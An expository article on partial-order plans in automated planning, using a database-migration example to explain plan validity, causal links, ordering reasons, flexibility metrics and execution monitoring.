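# Partial-order and least-commitment plans as specifications that permit many executions

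## What does a plan specify when it leaves choices open?

Automated planning is the branch of artificial intelligence concerned with working out a course of action in advance. *Refinement Planning as a Unifying Framework for Plan Synthesis* (Kambhampati, 1997) describes its standard form, classical planning. A program called a planner receives an initial state of the world, a goal, and a set of actions whose outcomes are certain. It must find a sequence of those actions that leads from the initial state to the goal.

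A plan can leave some of the order of its steps open. A recipe may require the cook to boil the water before adding the pasta but let the cook choose whether to grate the cheese before or after. The cook can then follow the recipe in several ways and picks one while cooking. Researchers call this kind of plan a partial-order plan and have worked with such plans since the mid-1970s.

### States, steps and validity

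*Execution Flexibility in Automated Planning* (Islam, Noor and colleagues, 2026) gives the definitions in their current form. A state assigns one value to each of a finite set of variables, and a variable together with its value is a fact, such as "the old database is online". Every action has a precondition and an effect, both of which are sets of facts. An action can run in a state exactly when every fact in its precondition holds there. Running it sets each variable in its effect to the value given there and leaves the others unchanged. The goal is also a set of facts, usually a small one, and variables it doesn't mention can have any value in the final state.

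A step is one occurrence of an action in a plan. If a plan includes the same test twice, the two runs are separate steps but the same action.

A total-order plan fixes the position of every step. Checking one means going through the steps in order from the initial state. The plan is valid if each step's precondition holds in the state that the earlier steps have produced and the goal holds at the end.

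A partial-order plan is a pair ⟨*S*, ≺⟩, where *S* is a set of steps and ≺ is a set of ordering constraints. The constraint *a* ≺ *b* means that step *a* must come before step *b*, though other steps may come between them. No step may come before itself, and if *a* ≺ *b* and *b* ≺ *c*, then *a* ≺ *c*. A linearization of the plan is a sequence of all its steps that satisfies every constraint.

Bäckström (1998), in *Computational Aspects of Reordering Plans*, defines a partial-order plan as valid if and only if every one of its linearizations is valid. Everything else here depends on this definition. It extends a validity test for single sequences to partial orders, so it works for any planning language that has such a test. Bäckström points out that it also lets a partial-order plan be read as a compact representation of a set of total-order plans.

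### A database move in six steps

Suppose a software agent has to move a company's database to a new location. The goal is that a tested copy exists, the old database is gone, and the users have received notice. At the start, the old database is online, no copy exists, and the users have not received notice.

| Step | What the agent does | What must hold first | What becomes true |
|---|---|---|---|
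| B | Backs up the old database | Old database online | Backup exists |
| C | Creates the new database | Nothing | New database exists |
| M | Copies the data | Backup exists, new database exists, old database online | Data copied |
| T | Tests the copy | Data copied | Copy tested |
| D | Deletes the old database | Copy tested | Old database gone |
| N | Notifies the users | Nothing | Users notified |

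The plan consists of six steps (B, C, M, T, D and N) and four ordering constraints: B ≺ M, C ≺ M, M ≺ T and T ≺ D. Other orderings, such as B ≺ D, follow by transitivity. No constraint involves N.

The agent may therefore run B, C, M, T, D, N. It may also swap the first two steps (C, B, M, T, D, N), or send the notice first (N, B, C, M, T, D) or in the middle (B, C, M, N, T, D). The plan permits twelve sequences, since B and C can go in two orders and N can go in any of six places.

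The sequence B, C, M, D, T, N is forbidden. After B, C and M, the data are in both databases but nobody has tested the copy, so the precondition of D is false and the sequence fails at D.

If M ≺ D replaces the constraint T ≺ D, deletion has to wait for the copying but no longer for the test. The plan now has twenty-four linearizations. In twelve of them the test still comes before the deletion, and those still work. An agent following the plan might succeed every time for a year, but the plan is invalid because it also permits the other twelve, in which the deletion comes before the test.

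Whether a plan is valid depends on how its actions are described. The precondition on D in the table is a rule that somebody chose to write down. If they had forgotten it, the looser plan would have passed as valid, even though a real database server will delete a database whether or not anyone has tested the copy. Chapman (1985), in *Planning for Conjunctive Goals*, acknowledges that the usual descriptions are narrow, since they allow for no indirect effects and no uncertainty about what happens when a step runs.

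### What can stay open

A plan can leave more than the order of its steps to whoever carries it out. Chapman's planner, TWEAK, worked with plans that could leave open both the order of the steps and the objects they involve. It used variables for the objects. Step C might read "create a new database on server *x*", and step M "copy the data to server *y*". A constraint can then require *x* and *y* to stand for the same server, as the move requires, or forbid *x* from being the server that holds the old database. Chapman called these codesignation and noncodesignation constraints. With three eligible servers, the twelve sequences of the database move become thirty-six different executions.

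The definition of validity also covers plans that leave the choice of objects open. The lecture slides *plan space planning* require every sequence that is totally ordered and totally instantiated, meaning that every variable has a definite value, to reach the goal. From here on, a permitted execution is any sequence of actions that satisfies all the plan's constraints, on objects as well as order.

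A plan can also leave the method open. "Test the copy" could mean comparing row counts in a few minutes or running all the company's queries overnight, and a plan may name the task without choosing between them. Task hierarchies, covered in a later section, express this formally.

A plan can also leave timing open. Bäckström distinguishes a plan, which specifies which actions to do and in what order, from a schedule, which gives each action an exact start time. The constraint T ≺ D holds whether the deletion follows the test by a second or a month.

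Under the basic definition, two unordered steps can run in either order, but not necessarily at the same time. Bäckström introduces a separate kind of plan for parallel execution. His example is a toy-car factory in which one workstation mounts the top on a chassis and another mounts the wheels. Either part can go on first, but the two cannot go on at once because the chassis can only be in one place at a time.

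### From cheaper search to freedom at execution

Planners first left orderings open because this made planning easier. The policy, called least commitment, is to make no decision until something forces it. The example used to justify it is the Sussman anomaly, a puzzle named after Gerald Sussman, whose planner HACKER encountered it in 1973. Chapman gives the details. Block *c* sits on block *a*, and block *b* is beside them on the table. The goal is a tower with *a* on *b* and *b* on *c*. Only one block can move at a time, and only if nothing is on top of it.

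A planner that finishes one half of the goal before starting the other gets stuck, whichever half it starts with. If it first puts *b* on *c*, *a* lies under both of them and cannot move. If it first clears *a* and puts it on *b*, *b* cannot go onto *c* because *a* is on top of it. The solution is to move *c* to the table, then *b* onto *c*, then *a* onto *b*, so the planner has to start one half of the goal, complete the other, and then return to the first.

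In *The Nonlinear Nature of Plans*, Sacerdoti (1975) proposed representing a plan as a partial ordering of actions to avoid "premature commitments to a particular order for achieving subgoals". His program was NOAH, and Chapman's TWEAK was an attempt to rebuild such planners so that he could prove they worked. On the block puzzle, TWEAK adds the two stacking steps with no order between them. It adds a constraint only when one step could make the other's precondition false. By the end, the constraints fix the position of all three moves, so leaving the order open was useful only during the search.

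Later planners extended the approach to richer descriptions of actions. Penberthy and Weld's *UCPOP* (1992) handled preconditions that must hold for every object of a kind, and effects that occur only under certain conditions. They proved their planner sound (any plan it returns is correct) and complete (if a plan exists, it can find one).

Minton, Bresina and Drummond (1994), in *Total-Order and Partial-Order Planning*, examined how much search least commitment saves by comparing two planners that differed only in their treatment of order. When the total-order planner adds a step, it must consider every position where the step could go, and each position yields a separate plan to explore. The partial-order planner orders the new step only against steps that interact with it. In one example, the total-order planner gets three new plans and the partial-order planner gets two. They proved that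 the partial-order planner's search tree is never larger than the total-order planner's and can be exponentially smaller, because each plan in it represents a group of linearizations in the total-order tree, and these groups don't overlap.

However, a smaller tree did not always make a planner faster. In one domain, the partial-order planner was more efficient under depth-first search, which follows one line of choices to its end before backing up, but not when the search sampled lines of choices at random.

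Minton and colleagues also considered the argument that partial-order plans are worth having because they allow more freedom at execution. They called this "at best, a weak justification" for partial-order planners, because anyone who wants a flexible plan can run a total-order planner and then remove the unnecessary orderings from its output with little extra computation.

I think that this is right as an argument about planners, and it takes nothing away from flexible plans.

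Their objection assumes that a flexible plan can be produced with little computation, and the field has largely developed as they described. Islam and colleagues describe removing unnecessary orderings from a fast planner's sequential plan as a practical alternative, and they rate the results by how much freedom is left at execution. Noor and Siddiqui, in *Improving Execution Concurrency in Partial-Order Plans via Block-Substitution* (2024), describe least commitment itself as a search for flexible plans that let decisions wait until execution. This concern with execution was a minor theme at first, although Sacerdoti (1975), in *A Structure For Plans and Behavior*, already used NOAH's plans to monitor execution as well as to solve problems.

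### Who chooses, and what the reviewer approves

An executor can follow the database plan without a list of the twelve sequences by running, at each moment, any remaining step whose predecessors are all complete. Li, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *De-Linearizing Agent Traces*, call the set of such steps the frontier. At the start of the database move, the frontier is B, C and N. After the agent runs B, the frontier is C and N. M joins the frontier once both B and C are complete.

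Their own case is close to the database move. They collected logs in which different language models had successfully set up the same cloud services, and treated each log as one linearization, possibly with errors, of an unwritten partial order. In their main example, the agent creates a private network first. It then creates a virtual switch and a security group in either order, adds rules to the security group any time after creating it, and starts the servers last. That plan has three linearizations. A single log contains only one of them, so it can't show which parts of the order mattered.

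Li and colleagues had to infer the constraints, so they had to decide which errors were worse. A surplus constraint only keeps some steps from running in parallel, but a missing one lets a step start too early, which crashes the run. They therefore suggest keeping a constraint whenever its estimated probability is at least one third. Someone who reads a plan before it runs faces the same asymmetry, because a surplus constraint removes good sequences from the permitted set, while a missing one can let bad sequences in.

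Approving a partial-order plan means accepting every execution it permits. Chapman wrote of a finished but incomplete plan that "any of its completions can be chosen for execution", and the executor makes that choice after the reviewer has approved the plan. He also used two terms that help describe what a reader can rely on. A fact is necessarily true at some point in a plan if it is true there in every completion, and possibly true if it is true there in at least one. When the agent deletes the old database, it is necessarily true that a backup exists but only possibly true that the users know about the move.

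All twelve sequences reach the goal, but a reviewer may still prefer some to others. If B runs before C and the new database takes an hour to create, the backup is an hour old when the copying starts. If N runs first and the copying then fails, users have been told about a move that didn't happen. The table doesn't include the age of the backup or the chance of failure, so nothing in the plan ranks one sequence above another. A reviewer who wants the notice to go out after the test and before the deletion has to add T ≺ N and N ≺ D, which leaves two of the twelve sequences.

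## Why is one step ordered before another?

A planner that leaves the order of steps open must still find the orderings the plan needs. The standard method, partial-order causal-link planning, adds an ordering only when one step needs a fact that another step supplies or could undo. *Systematic Nonlinear Planning* (McAllester and Rosenblatt, 1991) presented a simple version based on Austin Tate's earlier planner NONLIN. Chapman's TWEAK had to test repeatedly whether a fact held in every linearization of the unfinished plan. Tate's procedure avoids that test by keeping causal links, which record which step supplies which fact to which other step.

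### From the goal back to the start

The planner begins with two artificial steps. Start comes before every other step, and its effects are the facts of the initial state. End comes after every other step, and its preconditions are the goal. The planner then repeats four operations:

1. It picks a precondition that has no supplier yet.
2. It chooses a supplier, which can be Start, another step already in the plan, or a new step.
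3. It records a causal link from the supplier to the step that needs the fact, and orders the supplier first. If the supplier is new, its own preconditions now need suppliers too.
4. It looks for threats, which are steps that could fall between the two ends of a causal link and undo its fact. It orders each of them either before the supplier or after the step that needs the fact.

The planner stops when every precondition has a link and no link is under threat.

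In the database move, End needs three facts: the users have received notice, the old database is gone, and a tested copy exists. The planner adds N to notify the users, and N has no preconditions. It adds D to remove the old database. D also needs a tested copy, so the planner adds T and links it to both D and End. T needs copied data, so the planner adds M. M needs a backup, a new database, and an old database that is still online. B supplies the backup, and C supplies the new database. Start supplies the fact that the old database is online to both M and B.

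The plan now has nine causal links, one for each precondition. Four of them run between ordinary steps (B to M, C to M, M to T and T to D), and these give the plan its four ordering constraints. The only link from N goes to End, so N can run at any time.

Kvarnström's (2018) lecture slides, *Plan-Space Planning / Partial Order Causal Link Planning*, explain when such a planner has to backtrack. The slides call an unsupplied precondition or a threat a "flaw", meaning unfinished work rather than a mistake. The planner must eventually repair every flaw, so it can take them in any order without losing a solution. However, its choice of supplier for a precondition, or of step ordering to resolve a threat, can make a later repair impossible. The planner then has to go back and try another choice.

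### Moving a threat out of the way

The planner did not need to apply operation 4 to the database plan. D takes the old database offline, so B and M would fail if they ran after it, but D already has to wait for T, which comes after B and M.

Suppose, though, that the goal also requires an encrypted disk on the new server, and that encrypting the disk (step E) erases its contents. E then threatens several links, because it could destroy the new database before M uses it, the copied data before T tests them, or the tested copy that D and End both need.

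The planner might start with the link from C to M and put E after M. The link from M to T then forces E after T. But there E would erase the tested copy that the goal requires, and E can't come after End, so the planner backtracks and puts E before C. That single constraint removes every threat, because M and T come after C.

Researchers call the two moves promotion and demotion, but they don't agree on which is which. Islam and colleagues use "promotion" for putting the threatening step before the supplier, while some older introductions use it for putting the threatening step after the step that needs the fact.

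### Choosing the objects later

The planner can also wait to choose objects. In Kvarnström's worked example, a shopper wants to end up at home with a drill, milk and bananas. The planner adds three purchases, each with a variable for the shop. No action can make a shop sell drills, so the drill must come from a shop that sells them in the initial state, and only the hardware store does. The planner therefore adds a binding constraint, a requirement on what a variable may stand for, which sets the drill's shop to the hardware store. It sets the other two shops to the supermarket in the same way.

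In the finished plan, every shop has been chosen, and the shopper can decide only whether to buy the milk or the bananas first. This is common, because many causal-link planners don't finish until each variable stands for one object. Until then, a threat may be only potential. For example, a step that clears server *z* threatens a database on server *x* only if *x* and *z* turn out to be the same server.

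A planner can also use a binding constraint to remove such a threat. Suppose the goal requires an encrypted disk on any one of three eligible servers. E encrypts server *z*, and C creates the new database on server *x*. The planner can add E ≺ C and leave the choice of both servers open, which permits 21 sequences for each of nine choices of servers, or 189 executions. Or it can require *x* ≠ *z*. E can then run at any time, and the plan permits 84 sequences for each of six choices of servers, or 504 executions.

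Each repair rules out some executions that would have worked. A plan that required "E ≺ C or *x* ≠ *z*" would permit all 567 that work. *Plan Relaxation via Action Debinding and Deordering* (Waters, Nebel and colleagues, 2018) studies finished plans with constraints like this, which can combine orderings and bindings with "and", "or" and "not". The executor of such a plan chooses both the order of the steps and the objects they use, but finding even one permitted execution can take a lot of computation.

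Their barman example shows that the choice of objects can itself create an ordering. The barman has two hands, one shot glass and one shaker, and he makes a cocktail in eleven steps. In the original plan, he holds the glass in his right hand, pours both ingredients into the shaker, then puts the glass down and picks up the shaker with the same hand. He must put the glass down first because a hand has to be empty to pick anything up. No other pair of steps can change places either. If he holds the glass in his left hand instead, his right hand is already free to pick up the shaker, so he can do those two steps in either order.

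### Three reasons for an ordering

Siddiqui and Haslum (2015), in *Continuing Plan Quality Optimisation*, sort the reasons for ordering one step before another into three types. They write each with the fact it concerns:

- **PC, producer–consumer:** the earlier step makes the fact true and the later step needs it. In the reverse order, the fact may not hold yet when the step that needs it runs.
- **CD, consumer–deleter:** the earlier step needs the fact and the later step makes it false. In the reverse order, the fact may be gone before the step that needs it runs.
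- **DP, deleter–producer:** the earlier step makes the fact false and the later step makes it true. In the reverse order, the deleter may undo the producer's work, and a step that relies on it fails. If no such step exists, the two need no ordering.

PC orderings come from the causal links, and CD and DP orderings come from the two ways of dealing with a threat. Islam and colleagues call CD and DP orderings CT and TP, using "threat" in place of "deleter".

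Here are the labels for the database move:

| Ordering | Reason | What goes wrong in the reverse order |
|---|---|---|
| B ≺ M | PC(backup exists) | M runs without a backup |
| C ≺ M | PC(new database exists) | M has nowhere to put the data |
| M ≺ T | PC(data copied) | T has nothing to test |
| T ≺ D | PC(copy tested) | D deletes the original before the test |
| B ≺ D | CD(old database online) | B has nothing to back up |
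| M ≺ D | CD(old database online) | M has nothing to copy |

The plan contains no DP ordering until the encryption step joins it. E ≺ C then has the reason DP(new database exists).

One ordering can have several reasons, and they can concern different facts. If the new database also needed an encrypted disk, E ≺ C would have a PC reason as well, so C could not run first even if the problem of erased data were solved.

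Neither ordering in the last two rows of the table is among the plan's four constraints, because both follow from the chain through M, T and D. Siddiqui and Haslum attach reasons only to basic orderings, meaning those that don't follow from others. A list made their way would therefore contain four PC reasons and wouldn't mention that deleting the old database too early destroys the data. That reason still applies, and it matters as soon as somebody removes T ≺ D.

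### When the action model leaves something out

Suppose someone forgot to list "copy tested" as something D needs. The planner still adds D to get rid of the old database and T to supply the tested copy in the goal, but it has no need to link T to D. When it links Start to M for the fact that the old database is online, D could fall between them. D can't go before Start, so the planner adds M ≺ D, with the reason CD(old database online).

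It finishes with B ≺ M, C ≺ M, M ≺ T and M ≺ D. This is the looser plan described earlier, which permits 24 executions instead of 12. In half of the 24, the deletion comes before the test.

The plan now counts as valid because all 24 executions end with a tested copy, no old database and informed users. The planner made no mistake, and a better planner given the same description wouldn't help.

Deleting first does no harm in the model because outcomes in classical planning are certain and the test always succeeds. In practice, a company tests the copy before deleting the old database because the test might fail, and it would then want the old database. The model cannot express that possibility of failure. The precondition on D stands in for it, and without the precondition nothing in the model makes the order matter.

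The label PC covers both rules of this kind and physical necessities. M can't copy data into a database that doesn't exist, so C ≺ M would hold whoever wrote the description. B ≺ M holds only because somebody decided that M shouldn't copy data without a backup, although it could. To tell which orderings depend on somebody remembering a rule, a reviewer has to look at the fact in brackets and know something about databases.

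### Orderings without a reason

A total-order planner might order the steps of the database move as B, C, M, T, D, N. The table lists a reason for the order of three of the five neighbouring pairs. It lists none for B ≺ C or D ≺ N, and swapping the steps in either pair would not cost any step a precondition.

The ordering B ≺ C is probably an accident of the search, since nobody is likely to care whether the backup comes before the empty database. D ≺ N could also be an accident, or it could be what the author wanted, because notifying users only after the move is complete is a sensible policy. If a person wrote the sequence or edited the planner's output, the position of N might be the only record of that policy.

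The plan alone doesn't show whether an ordering is arbitrary or reflects an unstated requirement, because the set of reasons is empty in both cases. A program that removes unneeded orderings will drop both kinds. The plan's author can prevent this by stating the requirement in a form the program can use, for instance by making "old database gone" a precondition of N. The ordering D ≺ N then has a PC reason.

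So a missing reason for an ordering is something to ask the author about. It is evidence only that the facts somebody wrote down don't require the ordering.

### What a reviewer can learn from the reasons

*POP ≡ POCL, Right?* (Bercher and Olz, 2020) describes causal links as originally a technical device for documenting and verifying the progress of the search. The record is also useful after the search. *Improving Plan Execution Flexibility using Block-Substitution* (Noor and Siddiqui, 2026) recommends the labels for tracing the reasoning behind a plan's orderings, and *Block-structured plan deordering* (Siddiqui and Haslum, 2012) lists explaining a plan to a user among the uses of partial order.

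A reviewer of the database move can check nine causal links instead of reading twelve sequences. Only D makes false a condition that another step needs, so to rule out threats the reviewer only has to confirm that B and M both precede D. The links also show the consequences of a change. If the reviewer wants to drop the backup, the link from B to M shows that M would lose a precondition. In the barman's case, the reason PC(right hand empty) shows that the ordering depends on which hand he uses, so a reviewer who wants to allow more orderings knows to change that choice.

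The links can also help a reviewer find a missing precondition, although nobody has recorded a reason for the missing ordering. In the faulty version of the database plan, the only link from T goes to End, so no other step waits for the result of the test. This is unusual for a test, and a reviewer who follows the links from each safety check will notice it, but someone reading a single sequence in which the test happens to come first probably won't.

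A recorded reason shows that two steps conflict, but it doesn't always show why the planner settled the conflict as it did. In Kvarnström's shopping example, buying the drill requires being at the hardware store, and leaving undoes that condition, so the shopper has to buy the drill before going on to the supermarket. That is a good CD reason, but the shopper could also have visited the supermarket first, and the planner picked one of two workable routes.

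An ordering can also have a reason and still be unnecessary. Bercher and Olz reproduce an abstract example by Kambhampati, which two workers sharing a tool cabinet can illustrate. The goal is a drilled hole, a cut board and a locked cabinet. One worker's first step is to take out a drill and leave the cabinet unlocked, and the second is to drill a hole, put the drill back and lock the cabinet. The other worker does the same with a saw to cut a board. The plan fixes the order of each worker's two steps and has no other constraints.

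All six linearizations of this plan reach the goal, because the last step always locks the cabinet. But a causal link must have one step as the supplier of "cabinet locked". If that step is the first worker's return of the drill, the second worker might take out the saw afterwards, which counts as a threat. The planner therefore requires the second worker to take out the saw before the first puts back the drill. This ordering has a regular DP reason, but it rules out one of the six executions, all of which worked.

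Every plan that passes the causal-link test is valid, but some valid plans fail it. Bercher and Olz think researchers have largely forgotten this difference. Noor and Siddiqui still give unthreatened links as the condition for a valid plan, and the cabinet plan as it stands doesn't meet that condition. The orderings needed to pass the test are surplus constraints, which are the less dangerous kind of error for a reviewer.

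Siddiqui and Haslum (2015) avoid it by defining a threat more carefully. A step that undoes a fact doesn't count as a threat if another step is certain to restore the fact before anyone needs it. Chapman had called such a restoring step a "white knight". Under this definition, the link from the returned drill to the locked cabinet can stay, and the plan keeps all six executions. In three of them, however, the second worker locks the cabinet last, so the link names the wrong step.

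## How is the freedom in a plan measured?

The database move permits twelve sequences, few enough to list on a page. Planners also produce plans with two or three hundred steps, which permit too many sequences to list. Researchers therefore describe the freedom in a plan with a few numbers. Which of two plans is freer sometimes depends on the number used.

### Counting free pairs

The usual number is flex, the share of step pairs that a plan leaves unordered. A plan with *n* steps has *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs. If the plan fixes the order of *k* of them, then

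flex = 1 − *k* / (*n*(*n* − 1)/2).

The database move has six steps, which form fifteen pairs. Its four written constraints each order one pair, and five more orderings follow by transitivity (B ≺ T, B ≺ D, C ≺ T, C ≺ D and M ≺ D). Nine pairs therefore have a fixed order, so flex is 1 − 9/15 = 0.4. The six free pairs are B with C, and N with each of the other five steps.

The formula for flex has to count implied orderings as well as written ones. A fixed sequence of six steps needs only five written constraints, so counting only those would give it a flex of 0.67, even though the executor has no choice. With the implied orderings included, a total-order plan has a flex of 0 and a plan without ordering constraints has a flex of 1. Muise, Beck and McIlraith (2016), in *Optimal Partial-Order Plan Relaxation via MaxSAT*, chose the number of pairs of steps as the denominator because the traditional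 one, *n*², exceeds the number of ordering constraints a plan could have.

Flex is typically low. Islam and colleagues took 3,345 plans from 46 domains of the International Planning Competitions, where a domain is a family of problems that share the same actions. After a standard method had removed unneeded orderings, mean flex was 0.247, so on average about three quarters of the pairs of actions in a plan still had a fixed order. Flex also varies widely between domains. Muise, Beck and McIlraith set aside 18 domains because their plans had an average flex below 0.1. In the 15 domains they kept, average flex ranged from 0.16 for moving oil through pipelines to 0.96 for woodworking.

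Flex covers only the order of steps, so it stays at 0.4 even if the plan also leaves the choice of server open.

### Counting sequences

The number of linearizations is a more direct measure, because each linearization is a sequence that the executor can choose and the reviewer accepts. Six steps can go in 720 orders, and the database plan permits twelve of them, or one in sixty. From its flex of 0.4 alone, a reader would probably have guessed a much larger share.

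For small plans, two rules in *Counting Linear Extensions of Sparse Posets*, by Kangas, Hankala and colleagues, give the number of possible sequences without listing them. One applies when the steps fall into two groups with no constraint between them. The total is the number of sequences for the first group, times the number for the second, times the number of ways to interleave the groups. In the database move, N alone has 1 sequence, the other five steps have 2, and the groups can be interleaved in 6 ways, so the plan permits 1 × 2 × 6 = 12 sequences.

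The other rule works for any plan. For each step that could go first, we count the possible sequences of the remaining steps, then add up the counts. In the database move, there are five sequences if B goes first, five if C does, and two if N does, which again makes twelve.

A program that applied only the second rule and stored nothing would in effect write out every sequence. Storing results saves work because different sequences can leave the same steps to do. B followed by C leaves the same steps as C followed by B, so the program can count the orderings of those steps once and use the answer twice. Two independent ten-step chains have 184,756 linearizations in total, but each chain can be at only eleven points, so the program has to consider only 121 different sets of remaining steps.

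In the worst case, however, a plan with *n* steps has about 2*ⁿ* such sets, which is more than a billion for thirty steps. Kangas and colleagues cite a 1991 proof that exact counting is #P-complete, which means it is at least as hard as any other problem of counting solutions that are each quick to check. No known method is fast for every plan, and there probably isn't one, because it would imply that P = NP, which few computer scientists believe. A reviewer might care more about the share of permitted sequences in which one given step comes before another, but that is just as hard to compute.

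Much depends on the shape of the plan. Kangas and colleagues list several kinds that are easier to count:

- Plans of small width, where width is the size of the largest set of steps with no ordering among them. The database move has width 3, because B, C and N are all unordered. For any fixed width, the method of remembered results takes polynomial time.
- Series-parallel plans, which consist of parts placed either one after another or side by side. The database move is one of these too.
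- Plans whose diagram of basic orderings is a tree or close to one. Their own algorithm takes time of order *n*^(*t*+4), where *t*, the treewidth, measures how far the diagram is from a tree.

Randomized methods can also estimate the number of sequences any plan permits, to any chosen accuracy, in polynomial time. A rough estimate is enough to show whether a plan permits a thousand sequences or a billion. Flex remains popular because pairs are easy to count, and a program searching for the freest version of a plan has to compare many candidates.

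### How well flex predicts the count

Muise, Beck and McIlraith tested how closely flex tracks the number of linearizations. They generated 10,000 random partial orders of twenty steps, a hundred for each target value of flex, with targets 0.01 apart. They added constraints to each order until it reached its target, then counted its linearizations and divided by 20!, the number of ways to order twenty steps without constraints. The correlation between flex and the logarithm of this fraction was 0.991, where 1 would be a perfect linear relationship.

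That is a strong result, but it concerns the logarithm of the number of sequences. If the line were perfectly straight, a rise of 0.1 in flex would multiply the number itself by about seventy in a twenty-step plan, and by much more in a longer one. The relation is also slightly curved, so the best straight line overestimates the count for tightly constrained plans and underestimates it for loose ones.

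The test plans also covered the whole range from fixed sequences to no constraints at all, and a range that wide makes a high correlation easier to get. People usually want to choose between plans with similar flex, where it is a weaker guide:

| Steps | Constraints | Ordered pairs | Flex | Linearizations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | *a* ≺ *b*, *c* ≺ *d* | 2 of 6 | 0.67 | 6 |
| 4 | *a* ≺ *b*, *a* ≺ *c* | 2 of 6 | 0.67 | 8 |
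| 5 | *a* ≺ *b*, *b* ≺ *c* | 3 of 10 | 0.70 | 20 |
| 5 | *a* before each of *b*, *c*, *d*, *e* | 4 of 10 | 0.60 | 24 |

In the first plan, the two constraints concern different steps, so each halves the number of possible sequences, leaving six of the 24. In the second, both constraints require *a* to come before another step. A sequence that satisfies one is likely to satisfy the other, so together they rule out fewer sequences. Flex doesn't measure this overlap. Of the five-step plans, the one with the higher flex even permits fewer sequences.

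Such reversals also occur in plans for benchmark problems. Muise and colleagues loosened each plan by two methods, covered in the next section, and could count the linearizations of both versions in 203 problems. The counts differed in 51. In one airport problem, one version permitted more than 10¹³ times as many linearizations as the other. In three problems, the version with at least as much flex permitted fewer linearizations.

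### Slack and other substitutes for the count

In *Mathematical Programming Models for Optimizing Partial-Order Plan Flexibility*, Say, Cire and Beck compared three substitutes for the number of linearizations, which they call proxy functions. One counts all ordered pairs, including implied ones, and amounts to flex when the steps don't change. Another counts only the orderings that a causal link or a threat directly requires. The database move has nine ordered pairs and six directly required orderings, which are the six in the earlier table of reasons.

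The third proxy comes from scheduling, where it measures how well a timetable can absorb delays. Each step's window runs from its earliest start to its latest finish. A step can't start until every step that must precede it has finished, and it must finish early enough to leave time for every step that must follow it. A step's slack is the length of its window minus its duration.

Suppose the company gives the agent from 22:00 to 06:00 to move the database:

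| Step | Duration | Earliest start | Latest finish | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B: back up | 2 h | 22:00 | 02:00 | 2 h |
| C: create | 1 h | 22:00 | 02:00 | 3 h |
| M: copy | 2 h | 00:00 | 04:00 | 2 h |
| T: test | 1 h | 02:00 | 05:00 | 2 h |
| D: delete | 1 h | 03:00 | 06:00 | 2 h |
| N: notify | 1 h | 22:00 | 06:00 | 7 h |

The test takes one hour. It can start at 02:00 at the earliest and must finish by 05:00, which leaves two hours of slack.

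The total is 18 hours, but it counts the same two hours of slack four times, once each for B, M, T and D. If the backup starts two hours late, the other three steps have no slack left.

The table's figures also depend on the agent being able to do several things at once. The six durations add up to eight hours, so an agent that does one step at a time has no room for delay, though it can still choose when to send the notice. Say and colleagues set the overall window equal to the sum of the durations because the steps in their plans run one at a time. Slack then measures how far a step can move within the sequence, not how late the agent can run. For plans without durations, Say and colleagues give every step one unit of time. The database move then has 15 units of slack, two for each of the five linked steps and five for N.

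No proxy is always the best of the three. For each pair, Say and colleagues found one small problem where optimising the first proxy gives more linearizations and another where optimising the second does. In practice the choice made little difference. They optimised all three on 144 competition problems, and in 99 of these they solved every version and could count the linearizations. The geometric mean was about 58 million linearizations when they maximised slack, 43 million when they minimised ordered pairs, and 32 million when they minimised the directly required orderings. Only the difference between the first two was statistically significant, and those two gave exactly the same count in 83 percent of the problems they compared.

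### Steps that can run at the same time

Flex counts every unordered pair of steps, even if the two steps can't run at the same time. In Bäckström's toy car example, the top and the wheels can be attached in either order but not at once, so flex is 1 even though a second workstation would save no time. *Improving Execution Concurrency in Partial-Order Plans via Block-Substitution* introduced cflex, the share of step pairs that are unordered and can also run at the same time. For the toy car, cflex is 0.

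In the database move, the two steps in each of the six free pairs could run at the same time, so cflex is 0.4, the same as flex. If the backup and the creation of the new database both needed an administrator account that allows one session at a time, cflex would fall to 5/15, or 0.33, but flex would stay at 0.4.

The paper's example is a lift that takes two passengers from the second floor to the third and another passenger from the first floor to the second. The plan has eleven steps, which form 55 pairs. At first only two pairs are free, because the two passengers who travel together can board in either order and leave in either order, so flex and cflex are both about 0.04. A program then groups ten of the steps into two trips, one of six steps and one of four, and lets either trip go first. This frees another 24 pairs and raises flex to 0.47. Cflex doesn't change, because both trips need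 the same lift. It rises to a similar level only if a second lift makes one of the trips.

A plan whose steps are grouped into blocks can have a high flex but few linearizations. In the example, the lift must finish one trip before it begins the other, so the grouping only doubles the number of permitted sequences, from four to eight. If the steps of the two trips could mix freely, the same 26 free pairs would allow 840 sequences. Islam and colleagues use flex to compare plans with and without blocks, so a higher score for the block plans doesn't necessarily mean that the executor has more sequences to choose from.

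### What the freedom is worth when something goes wrong

An executor may never need most of the sequences that a plan permits. In *Monitoring the Execution of Partial-Order Plans via Regression* (2011), Muise, McIlraith and Beck examined how much the extra sequences help when the world changes during execution.

They built a monitor, a program that observes the current state and decides whether the agent can continue and with which step. A monitor for a fixed sequence works backwards from the goal to compute, for each point, the facts that the remaining steps need. When something unexpected happens, it continues from the latest point whose facts all hold. If there is no such point, the agent needs a new plan. Their monitor does the same for all the linearizations of a partial-order plan at once, so it can switch from one to another.

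This needs a weaker standard than validity, which requires every linearization to work. They call a plan viable in a given state if at least one linearization ends with a sequence of steps that achieves the goal from that state. They argue that validity is too strict once the world has changed, because the agent needs only one way to finish.

Suppose the agent is following the sequence N, B, C, M, T, D and has just copied the data when the old database crashes and the mail system reports that the notice never arrived. A monitor for this sequence finds no point from which to continue, because sending the notice again would mean restarting the whole sequence, which includes backing up a database that is now offline. But the partial-order plan also permits B, C, M, T, D, N. The last three steps of that order need only the copied data, so the plan is still viable. The agent can test the copy,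 delete what is left of the old database and send the notice again.

The complete run is N, B, C, M, T, D, N. It is a sensible recovery, but it isn't one of the twelve sequences the reviewer approved, because the agent sends the notice twice.

Skipped steps could be worse than repeated ones. The monitor selects the shortest ending that works. If a rehearsal last month left behind a tested copy, the fact "copy tested" is true from the start, and the shortest ending is to delete the old database and notify the users. The agent would make no backup and copy no new data, although all twelve approved sequences include both. A monitor for a fixed sequence can skip steps in the same way. Approving a plan for use with either monitor therefore means approving every ending of every permitted sequence, from any state in which that ending reaches the goal.

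Muise, McIlraith and Beck measured the benefit by counting the states in which each monitor could find a next step. On five competition domains, the partial-order monitor could find one in 1 to 2.5 times as many states as the monitor for a fixed sequence. Longer plans didn't necessarily have higher ratios. The counts are approximate because they include states that could never arise.

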